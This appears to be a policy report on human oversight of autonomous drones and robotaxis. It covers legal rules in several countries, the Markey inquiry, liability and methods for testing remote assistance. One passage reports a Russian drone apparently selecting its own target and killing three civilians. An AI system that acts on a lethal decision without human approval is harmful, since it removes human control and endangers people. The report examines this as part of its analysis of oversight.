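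In Ukraine, a common compromise is *terminal guidance*. The operator picks a target on the video, and software flies the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Bondar (2025), in a study for the think tank CSIS, reports that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the operator can't correct the software if it switches to a similar vehicle next to the target. An army under pressure is unlikely to give up such a large gain in hits to be able to abort an attack late in the flight.

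US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that the department's weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each strike, and the directive allows autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them. Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can still end the attack by comparing its clock and position with stored limits, at least while it knows its position. These limits do not protect a civilian who enters the intended area during the attack.

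Approving strikes one at a time also becomes difficult with swarms. If 20 drones reach their targets within ten seconds, an operator has half a second for each. The operator can approve the whole attack beforehand, but is then judging the area, the kind of target and how reliably the software recognises it. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using swarm software from the company Swarmer, usually with about three drones. A person can still look at each target with three drones, so this use provides little evidence about overseeing groups of 100.

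Some drones may already choose targets without such approval. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone selected its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained an Nvidia computer module that can run image-recognition software. The module shows what the drone was capable of, but investigators would need the stored software or flight records to establish whether a person had picked the petrol station first. They may be able to read those files because the module was unencrypted. If a drone burns completely or encrypts its memory, people outside the unit that launched it may never find out whether a human chose the target.

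## What the law requires and who is held responsible

Road law traditionally depends on every vehicle having a driver, whom the authorities can license, fine and prosecute. When nobody is at the wheel, lawmakers have to decide whether a remote operator counts as the driver and, if not, who takes over the driver's duties. The table compares the main rules for such vehicles.

| Rules | Who must be available, and with what powers | Qualifications | How quickly | Vehicles per person |
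| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, autonomous vehicles | A technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off | Engineering or technician's qualification, driving licence, training | "Without delay" | No number |
| Germany, remote driving | A remote driver, who steers and brakes | Aged 21 or over, licence held for three years, training | Continuously, with a total delay of up to 0.2 seconds | One |
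| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed company, which detects and deals with problems | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| California | Remote staff who can stop the car and keep it stopped | Driving licence and training; a state permit for remote drivers | 30 seconds to answer first responders | No number, but the company must explain its staffing |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Whoever the maker's safety case relies on | Left to national law | Depends on the safety case | No number |
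| China, 2023 guidelines for driverless taxis | A remote safety operator, who monitors and intervenes | Professional qualification and training | No time set | Three at most, since relaxed |

### Germany's two jobs

German law separates advising a vehicle from driving it. The act on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and its implementing ordinance on 1 July 2022, according to the ministry draft *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024). The act created the *technical supervisor*, who can remotely switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle must still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and instead bring itself to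 a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must then contact any passengers without delay.

Technical supervisors don't have to watch the vehicles continuously. Their qualifications are demanding but suit only part of the job. An engineering degree helps them interpret a fault report but helps little with reading a police officer's gestures.

A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It makes the remote driver legally the driver while they control the vehicle or ought to be controlling it. The remote driver must work for the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, and take a breath test for alcohol before their shift. A monitoring system checks that they are present and attentive,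 and the vehicle stops itself if they leave their seat or ignore the system's warnings.

The ordinance caps remote driving at 80 km/h and also ties speed to latency. The delay from camera to screen and the delay from the controls to the vehicle may not normally exceed 0.2 seconds together. If the total rises to *t* seconds, the system has to display a lower speed, at which the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it previously did in 0.2 seconds:

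*adapted speed = current speed × 0.2 / t*

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the adapted speed is 40 km/h. If the delay persists after the vehicle has slowed, the system repeats the calculation and displays 32 km/h, so a connection that stays bad gradually slows the vehicle to a very low speed. The latencies that US companies gave Markey can't be compared directly with the German limit, because the limit includes the time taken to capture and display the video, and the companies' figures may not.

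### The UK's licensed operators

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously while someone monitors it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A company that relied on an employee in a following car to brake its robotaxi remotely could not claim that the robotaxi was driving autonomously.

When nobody inside is in charge of the vehicle, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This includes problems the vehicle does not report, so the operator would have to explain why it had not noticed a car driving into a closed lane.

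How strict that duty is will depend on the detailed licensing regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that small commercial pilot schemes could start in spring 2026 and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the licensing duties did not yet apply in late 2026.

### California's rules on remote staff

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires remote assistants to have a valid driving licence and a certificate for each type of request they handle. Remote drivers must also have a state permit, have been licensed for three years and have a fairly clean record, with no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Both groups must be able to stop the car in its path, keep it there and follow first responders' instructions.

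The rules do not specify how many vehicles each assistant may handle. A company must tell the DMV how it calculates the number of assistants it needs, and its safety case must state its average and maximum latency. It must also describe what triggers a request and how quickly staff respond. The DMV should therefore receive several of the figures that companies withheld from Markey, though the public may not.

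Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official's message. These emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). They address a problem from the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo kept city dispatchers on hold. But both limits measure how fast the company reacts, so it can answer a call in ten seconds while its car still blocks an ambulance.

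California's definitions, like SAE's, leave the line between assisting and driving unclear. In California, a remote driver is someone who performs any part of the driving task in real time, and that task includes recognising and classifying objects. The Waymo agent who told a car in Austin that a school bus's signals were off was classifying something the car had detected. Under a literal reading, an agent who gave the same answer in California could be a remote driver. The DMV probably does not intend this, because it defines an assistant as someone who gives a car information, and its examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

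### UN, Chinese and EU rules

The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, for a vote by its parent body in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not apply by early December. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, run a safety management system and report on their vehicles once they are in use. It governs vehicle approval, so national law still has to determine who may work in an operations centre. An older UN regulation on Level 3 lane-keeping gives the person in the driver's seat at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its own emergency stop.

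China's Ministry of Transport guidelines of December 2023 limited each remote operator to three vehicles, a limit that has since been relaxed. The guidelines let a fully driverless taxi run without a safety operator on board if the city government agreed. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect but does not reflect how often the cars need help. Three cars that stop at every junction may be too many for one person. Cities add their own rules, including on liability. In Shenzhen, when a driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victims and can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

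Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves cars to type-approval law. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI used as a safety component. Article 14 sets no response times or staffing levels, so the Commission would have to set those itself.

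### The gap in US federal law

NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the states license drivers. A robotaxi's remote assistant is not equipment and, according to the companies, not a driver, so no federal standard covers the assistant's training, hours or location.

Senator Markey's office (2026) published the results of his inquiry on 31 March. He asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and promised a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency and reporting. In January, before the inquiry, his office had announced his AV Safety Data Act, which covers mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries.

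Other members of Congress have introduced broader proposals. Congressman Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act would clarify NHTSA's authority and make crash data more transparent, according to his office's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport package, would create national rules for driverless trucks and require their remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to work in the United States. A federal law could also displace state rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that some of California's design requirements may already encroach on NHTSA's authority under existing law.

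The companies argue that people who only advise should not face the rules that apply to drivers. Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers, because the truck decides whether and how to act on a suggestion. In Waymo's reply, however, McNamara rejects Markey's comparison of its agents to aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, while Waymo's agents deal with one request and move on.

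The comparison with dispatchers weakens the industry's case. US airline dispatchers never touch an aircraft's controls, yet they need a federal certificate and share legal responsibility with the captain for planning the flight. Lawmakers can therefore accept that an adviser isn't a driver and still set standards for the advice. These can differ from the standards for drivers, since reaction time matters little for an agent whose car is waiting safely, but knowledge of local traffic rules may matter a great deal.

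### The dispute over overseas operators

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. About half of its agents are there. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that none of the other six companies uses overseas staff. According to Senator Markey's findings, Waymo is also the only one of the seven where a substantial share of remote staff have no US driving licence.

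Senator Markey, a Democrat, is concerned about security, latency and whether overseas staff are qualified to judge American roads. His office argued in February that hostile actors could more easily seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, also objected to the Philippine operation and asked the Department of Transportation to investigate it, citing road safety and national security.

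Waymo answers that its agents cannot steer and that its cars do not have to follow their suggestions. The Philippine staff hold licences that the country's transport office recognises, speak English at an upper-intermediate level or better, and learn the road rules of the places they serve. They retrain every six months. Only staff in the United States handle collisions or use the tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road. Waymo also limits each account to the features its user is certified to use.

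"Driver-like control" overstates what an intruder could do with an ordinary Waymo agent's tools. But someone who controlled a whole centre could give many cars wrong answers at once, and a car has limited means of checking an answer about, for example, a school bus. A centre in Arizona has the same weakness. Limiting what each account can do and using software to detect a sudden run of unusual answers would protect the cars wherever the staff are.

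The argument over licences is weak on both sides. A licence shows that someone once passed a driving test, which is little evidence that they can judge a street through a car's cameras. The agent who wrongly cleared the car to pass the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, but one error can't show that US staff are no better than staff abroad, and Waymo has published no comparison of error rates between its centres. Aurora gives a more practical reason for requiring a US licence: it lets the company check an applicant's driving record.

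A better reason to keep remote staff in the country is that a US court or investigator can compel a witness in Michigan to testify far more easily than one in Manila. The Law Commission of England and Wales (2023), in *Remote Driving*, recommended banning remote driving from abroad, partly because the law is harder to enforce there. Germany requires both the remote driver and the equipment to be in the country. Both examples concern people who steer. For remote assistants, California requires a "valid driver's license" but does not specify which country must have issued it, so a Philippine licence may be enough.

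Some companies have decided for themselves where their remote assistants will work. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reports that Bot Auto, a driverless truck developer, has promised to keep its assistants in the United States.

### Who pays after a failed intervention

An injured person could sue the remote operator, but few operators could pay for a serious injury. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so the injured person can usually bring a claim against the company over an operator's mistake. Claims involving contractors are more complicated. For example, Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through vendor companies, so a claimant would probably have to show that Waymo controlled the agents' work closely enough to be liable for their mistakes.

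A claimant can also argue that the vehicle itself was defective, for instance because it acted on a wrong answer that its own sensors contradicted. This can be expensive to prove because the company holds the evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

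Juries can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had been using the company's Level 2 Autopilot. Dividing blame for a remote intervention would be harder, because a jury would have to consider the agent, the wording of the question, the video and the car's decision to act on the answer.

Germany and Great Britain spare the victim much of this work. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault, up to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in a crash involving an autonomous vehicle, which is twice the ordinary limit. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor or remote driver. In Great Britain, under an act of 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever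 was at fault. The insurer, not the victim, needs to know whether the agent, the software or the network failed. For remote driving, the German ordinance requires the keeper to store the driving data and release them to people who need them for a claim. In California, companies must show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond, but the victim still has to win the case or reach a settlement.

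Traffic fines raise a simpler problem, because there is nobody in the car for a police officer to ticket. According to Covington, California officers have been able since 1 July 2026 to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. The company would therefore be responsible for the offence in Austin, even though an agent's answer led to it.

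### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, even though that person had little control over the system. This shields the technology and its makers from some of the damage, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

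One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room's indicator light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, much as green indicators misled the pilot in Orlando. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

Elish's idea combines two separate claims, that the person had little control and that they bore most of the blame. Only the first fits the Cruise crash. The remote staff connected after the car had started dragging the woman, but the consequences fell mainly on the company. California suspended Cruise's permit, its chief executive resigned, and it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Both payments were for incomplete or false reports about the crash, and no one paid a criminal penalty for the software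 that made the car pull over.

### The Tempe prosecution

The safety driver was the only person criminally punished for the Tempe crash. In March 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in August 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

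The plea is difficult to reconcile with the claim that she had little control. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and enough time to use them if she had been paying attention. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the television show and was checking work messages on another phone, but either way she was not watching the road, which was her job. If the idea of a moral crumple zone excused her, it would excuse almost anyone who supervises a machine.

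The driver was negligent, but Uber also made the crash more likely by leaving her alone in the car without Volvo's automatic braking. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber paid compensation, but only the driver was convicted. Elish's account therefore fits how the criminal law divided the blame better than it fits the driver's conduct.

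A fairer way to judge an operator is to ask whether a careful person with the same tools, information and time would probably have prevented the harm. In Tempe, a careful person probably would have. The Cruise staff had almost no time, so a careful person in their place probably would not have. For the agent in Austin, the answer depends on what the video showed, which is not public. Investigators need to ask separately whether the company knew that such lapses were likely and could have guarded against them at a reasonable cost. The operator and the company can both be at fault by these tests, and in Tempe they most plausibly both were.

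The Law Commission applied similar reasoning to remote driving, recommending that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for failures beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that the company should face sanctions instead. To decide whether a failure was beyond the driver's control, a court would need a recording of what was on the driver's screen, including how delayed the picture was. Without it, the court could judge the driver by the car's own camera footage, which may be much clearer than the video the driver received.

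## Testing whether the oversight works

A company may be able to reconstruct one failed intervention for a court without knowing how often its interventions fail. To find out, it can measure how often each of four successive steps succeeds: the vehicle detects that it needs help, a person responds in time, the response is correct, and the vehicle carries it out.

The table follows 1,000 events that need a human through such a chain. The success rates are invented.

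| Link | Success rate | Events lost at this link | Events left | Share handled if this link never failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle recognises the event | 90% | 100 | 900 | 92% |
| A person answers in time | 95% | 45 | 855 | 87% |
| The answer is right | 98% | 17 | 838 | 85% |
| The vehicle carries it out | 99% | 8 | 830 | 84% |

In this example, the chain handles 83% of events, although every link works at least 90% of the time. The companies' letters to Markey describe the training of remote staff at length, but even training that made their answers perfect would raise that share only to 85%, or 17 more events per 1,000. Improving recognition from 90% to 99% would raise it to 91%.

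When the chain breaks, the vehicle may still protect people by itself. Koopman asks in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* what happens if a vehicle fails to seek help, cannot stay safe while it waits, or gets bad advice. Staying safe while waiting is not one of the four links, so a company has to measure it separately. If the vehicle's fallback keeps everyone safe in 90% of the 170 events that the chain fails to handle, 17 dangerous ones remain.

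### Measuring the right events

Multiplying the four rates gives the right total only if the company measures each rate among events that passed the previous link in the chain. Waymo's agents answer many simple questions, such as whether a car is clean, so their accuracy across all requests could be 98% even if they did much worse in emergencies. If they were right in only 80% of the emergencies they answered in time, the share of events handled in the table would be 68% instead of 83%.

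Links can also affect each other. Agents who hurry will answer more requests in time but may get more of them wrong, and an accuracy test without a time limit would miss this.

### Replays, drills and deliberate failures

The cheapest test is to replay recorded incidents. Waymo trains its agents on playback of real events, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations, according to its letter to Markey. Engineers can also run old sensor data through new software to check whether it now requests help. The test set needs harmless scenes that resemble dangerous ones, such as a parked school bus with its signals off. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by always telling the car to wait. A recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had answered differently. If an agent proposes a path the real car never took, the company needs a simulator to generate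 the view along it.

People who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention. Unannounced drills avoid this by placing a recorded request in the live queue, where an agent handles it between real ones. They measure waiting time and accuracy under an ordinary workload, including overnight. The system should withdraw a drill if a real request would otherwise have to wait.

Engineers can test the connection by interrupting it on a closed track. They might freeze the video and see whether the agent notices, or block only the return path so that the agent sees the scene but cannot answer. May Mobility writes that its system prevents vehicles from executing expired commands. A tester could check this by holding back an approval for 30 seconds, moving an obstacle into the vehicle's path and then releasing the approval. If a company says that a second operations centre takes over when the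 first fails, it can switch off the first during a quiet hour and time the transfer.

A surge exercise tests whether the staff can handle many requests at once. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small power cuts but overwhelmed its agents in the San Francisco blackout. A company can send thousands of simulated requests to a copy of its queue, staffed by off-duty agents, and have city dispatchers call the hotline at the same time. The exercise should continue until requests arrive faster than the agents can clear them, so that the company learns where that point is and whether managers withdraw cars before it.

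Reviewing a sample of agents' answers shows how they perform on real requests. Tesla writes that trained staff audit randomly chosen requests, and Waymo's team leads use sampled events in monthly coaching. The sample should be random because a company that reviews only complaints cannot calculate an error rate. Before seeing the agent's answer, the reviewer should judge the scene using footage that includes the seconds after the request, which may reveal a stop arm that was hidden at first. High-stakes questions are rare, so the company should review a larger share of them and report their error rate separately.

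### Finding events that produced no request

Reviewing requests for help can't reveal cases where a vehicle should have asked but didn't. May Mobility looks for mistakes in a database of interactions between its agents and vehicles, which would not contain such cases. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether other companies would know that their cars were breaking traffic rules before outsiders exposed it. He notes that the Austin reports came mainly from enforcement cameras on the school buses, while the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to see a violation.

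Watching random footage is an impractical way to find rare events. In the earlier example of a fleet with ten emergency minutes among 1.8 million minutes of driving a day, a reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 hours to find one. A better method is to collect events that other people recorded and check the driving logs for those times and places. Highway agencies list planned closures, police log calls about blocked streets, and passengers complain. Suppose these records show that a fleet's cars met 50 closures where they needed help, and the logs contain requests for 45. The cars then recognized that they needed help 90% of the time, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 97%.

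The records have to be independent of the cars' software. If the company uses the same software to search its old logs for closures, it may miss the same ones again, which would make recognition look nearly perfect.

### Reporting the slowest responses

A company should report the share of requests answered within the time budget, along with a high percentile, such as the time within which 99% of requests get an answer. The average response time can look good even when some answers come too late. Suppose an event leaves 20 seconds for an answer. One team answers every request in eight seconds. Another answers 95% of requests in four seconds and the rest in a minute. The second team has the better average, at 6.8 seconds, but answers one request in 20 too late.

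Even the 99th percentile wait time can miss a serious failure. A quarter has about 2,190 hours. If requests rise to ten times their normal rate for one hour, that hour contains less than 0.5% of the quarter's requests, so all of those requests could wait half an hour without changing the 99th percentile much. The company should therefore also report wait times for its worst hour.

Response-time statistics can miss some of the slowest cases if they leave out requests that nobody answers. If a car waits ten minutes and a roadside crew then drives it away, the company may have no answer time to record and may omit the case. Requests that a car resolves on its own after a few seconds belong in a separate count.

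### Why 3,000 trials

An agent who makes no mistakes in 100 drills may still make too many on the job. If agents get one drill in 1,000 wrong, the chance of getting *n* drills in a row right is 0.999ⁿ. For 100 drills this is 90%, so a perfect score is likely even at that error rate. For 3,000 drills it is about 5%. A company therefore needs about 3,000 drills without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

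In general, the number of error-free trials needed is about three divided by the error rate the company wants to rule out. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials with no mistakes, roughly 4,700 with one, or about 6,300 with two. It has to allow for mistakes when planning the test, because adding trials until the result looks good makes the confidence figure meaningless.

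At 30 seconds each, 3,000 drills take only 25 hours of agents' time, but finding 3,000 scenes that are different enough is much harder. If the company shows each of 30 scenes to 100 agents, it learns a lot about how agents handle those scenes but little about how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The result also describes the team as a whole, so one careless agent can easily go unnoticed.

A new version of the driving software can make old results for recognition and execution obsolete. Koopman makes a similar point about the miles companies accumulate. If Waymo's school bus violations were new in the autumn of 2025, the miles its cars had driven on earlier software did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Replays help because engineers can rerun every recording after each update.

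### The industry's standard and the TÜV SÜD audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE, publishes the guidance that US companies cite most often. Its first document on the subject, AVSC (2023), distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, describes the process from the vehicle's trigger to the human's response, lists data that an assistant might need, and makes suggestions on training. In August 2026 the consortium added AVSC (2026), a best practice on training, qualification, assessment and human factors. The 2023 document may gain influence abroad, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to cite it in guidance for the UN regulation.

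Koopman called the 2023 document "useful and timely" in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. According to that article, the consortium does not regard remote assistance as safety-critical, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, produced the report with the industry.

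A Waymo agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case, from January 2024, in which a Waymo car ran a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. Two known errors are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a wrong answer can put other people in danger.

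Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and, separately, its process for managing its safety case. The auditors spent several months on the work and several days at a remote assistance site. They examined training and daily practice and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the consortium's 2023 document. Waymo told Markey that the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether its agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them.

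This is more outside scrutiny than any of the other six companies reported to Markey, and a site visit can reveal whether staff follow the written procedures. But Waymo has not published an error rate, a distribution of response times or an estimate of missed requests from the audit. Within about two months of the announcement, its agents fell behind in the San Francisco blackout and one of them gave the wrong answer about the school bus. Both could happen at a company that followed the best practice, so they are not evidence that the auditors were wrong, but they do show that following it is weak evidence of how well the agents perform.

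The companies also helped write the standard. Interiano tells Markey that Aurora, a member of the consortium, "led the charge" to create its definitions. Engineers who run such systems know them best, but they have little reason to write a demanding limit that their own company might fail. In *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Koopman objects that nobody provides "ongoing independent oversight" of whether Waymo's daily practice matches its claims. One audit can't provide that oversight for a company that changes its software, staffing and cities every few months.

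### The dispute over request rates

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo argued that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro added security and privacy concerns. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves and that companies have no common way of counting, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Aurora said only that the frequency varies and offered a private briefing on proprietary details. Motional gave the share of its remote interactions that involved static obstacles but no overall rate, and Zoox gave no figure in its letter.

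The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that lawmakers and the public need figures on how often vehicles get help to judge the risks. Cummings suspects that companies hide these figures because they would be embarrassing. But Koopman told AutoVision News that while frequent calls might make a fleet expensive to run, the danger comes from a vehicle that should call for help but drives on "confused without realizing it".

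Koopman is right about safety, because a cautious car that requests help ten times an hour can be safer than one that requests it once and misses a road closure. Markey's office has a stronger case about autonomy, since a fleet that needs constant advice depends on people even if it is safe.

The request rate also matters for safety once someone knows how often agents' answers are wrong. Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If each ride had led to one answered request and agents had got one in 1,000 wrong, they would have given 400 wrong answers a week. With one answered request per 100 rides, they would have given four.

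May Mobility's objection about comparability is reasonable, but regulators can address it by setting a definition, much as California has done for stopped cars. In November 2024 the state's utilities regulator, CPUC (2024), began requiring robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo responds that only an expert who reviews each stop can tell whether the car needed that help. The company claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures on stops, although it chose to publish the count for the blackout.

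Waymo's competitors could learn something from a detailed breakdown by city and type of request, but they would probably gain little from one national figure a year, particularly if every company had to publish one.

### What crash statistics can show

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, by its own figures to June 2026. That is 18 crashes for every 100 by human drivers. Suppose one of those 18 came from a failure of remote assistance. If such failures doubled, there would be 19 crashes, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

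The statistics do put an upper limit on the harm remote staff could be causing, since the staff can't account for more than the 18. But the figures cover the software and the staff together, and the software does nearly all the driving. If the automatic braking is excellent, poor remote assistance can go unnoticed for years, especially if most requests come from cars that are standing still.

Crash counts also leave out harm without a collision, such as a stopped car delaying an ambulance, and they can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, even though their overall crash record was better. Both can be true because encounters with school buses make up a tiny part of all driving.

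### Figures an assessor should demand

Several groups have proposed measures for remote oversight. TRL's *In use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation* covers the remote operator, the automated system and the connection between them. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, which covers driverless trucks, includes transfers of control between the automation and people. Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for operations centres, including response time for stopped vehicles, disruptions to emergency responders, collisions involving remote assistance and centre downtime. The ten mostly count consequences and disruptions, so a company could score well even if its agents gave many wrong answers that happened to cause no harm. The table adds figures for the links.

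| Figure | What to insist on |
| --- | --- |
| Share of events needing help that produced a request | A list of events from sources other than the vehicles, and the number of events on it |
| Answered requests per 1,000 miles | One definition for all companies, with requests the vehicle resolved itself counted separately |
| Response time | The median, the 99th percentile and the worst hour, including requests that nobody answered |
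| Wrong answers | Rates by type of question, from reviewers who did not see the agent's answer first |
| Wrong answers the vehicle acted on | Every case with a possible injury or traffic offence, whether or not anyone was hurt |
| Right answers the vehicle failed to carry out | The reason for each failure and how long the vehicle remained stuck |
| Lost connections | How far vehicles drove afterwards, and how many stopped in a traffic lane |
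| Recovery time | The slowest cases as well as the average, by type of road |
| Delays to emergency services | The city's count beside the company's |
| Largest surge tested | Requests per hour, staff on duty and time to clear the queue |

Each figure should come with the number of cases behind it and the software version in use at the time. The assessor should choose which sessions to inspect, since a company that picks its own examples can easily leave out the bad ones. This requires the company to keep complete records. Koopman recommends that states require logs that identify the person involved in every remote interaction. Assessors, like courts, also need the video as it appeared on that person's screen.
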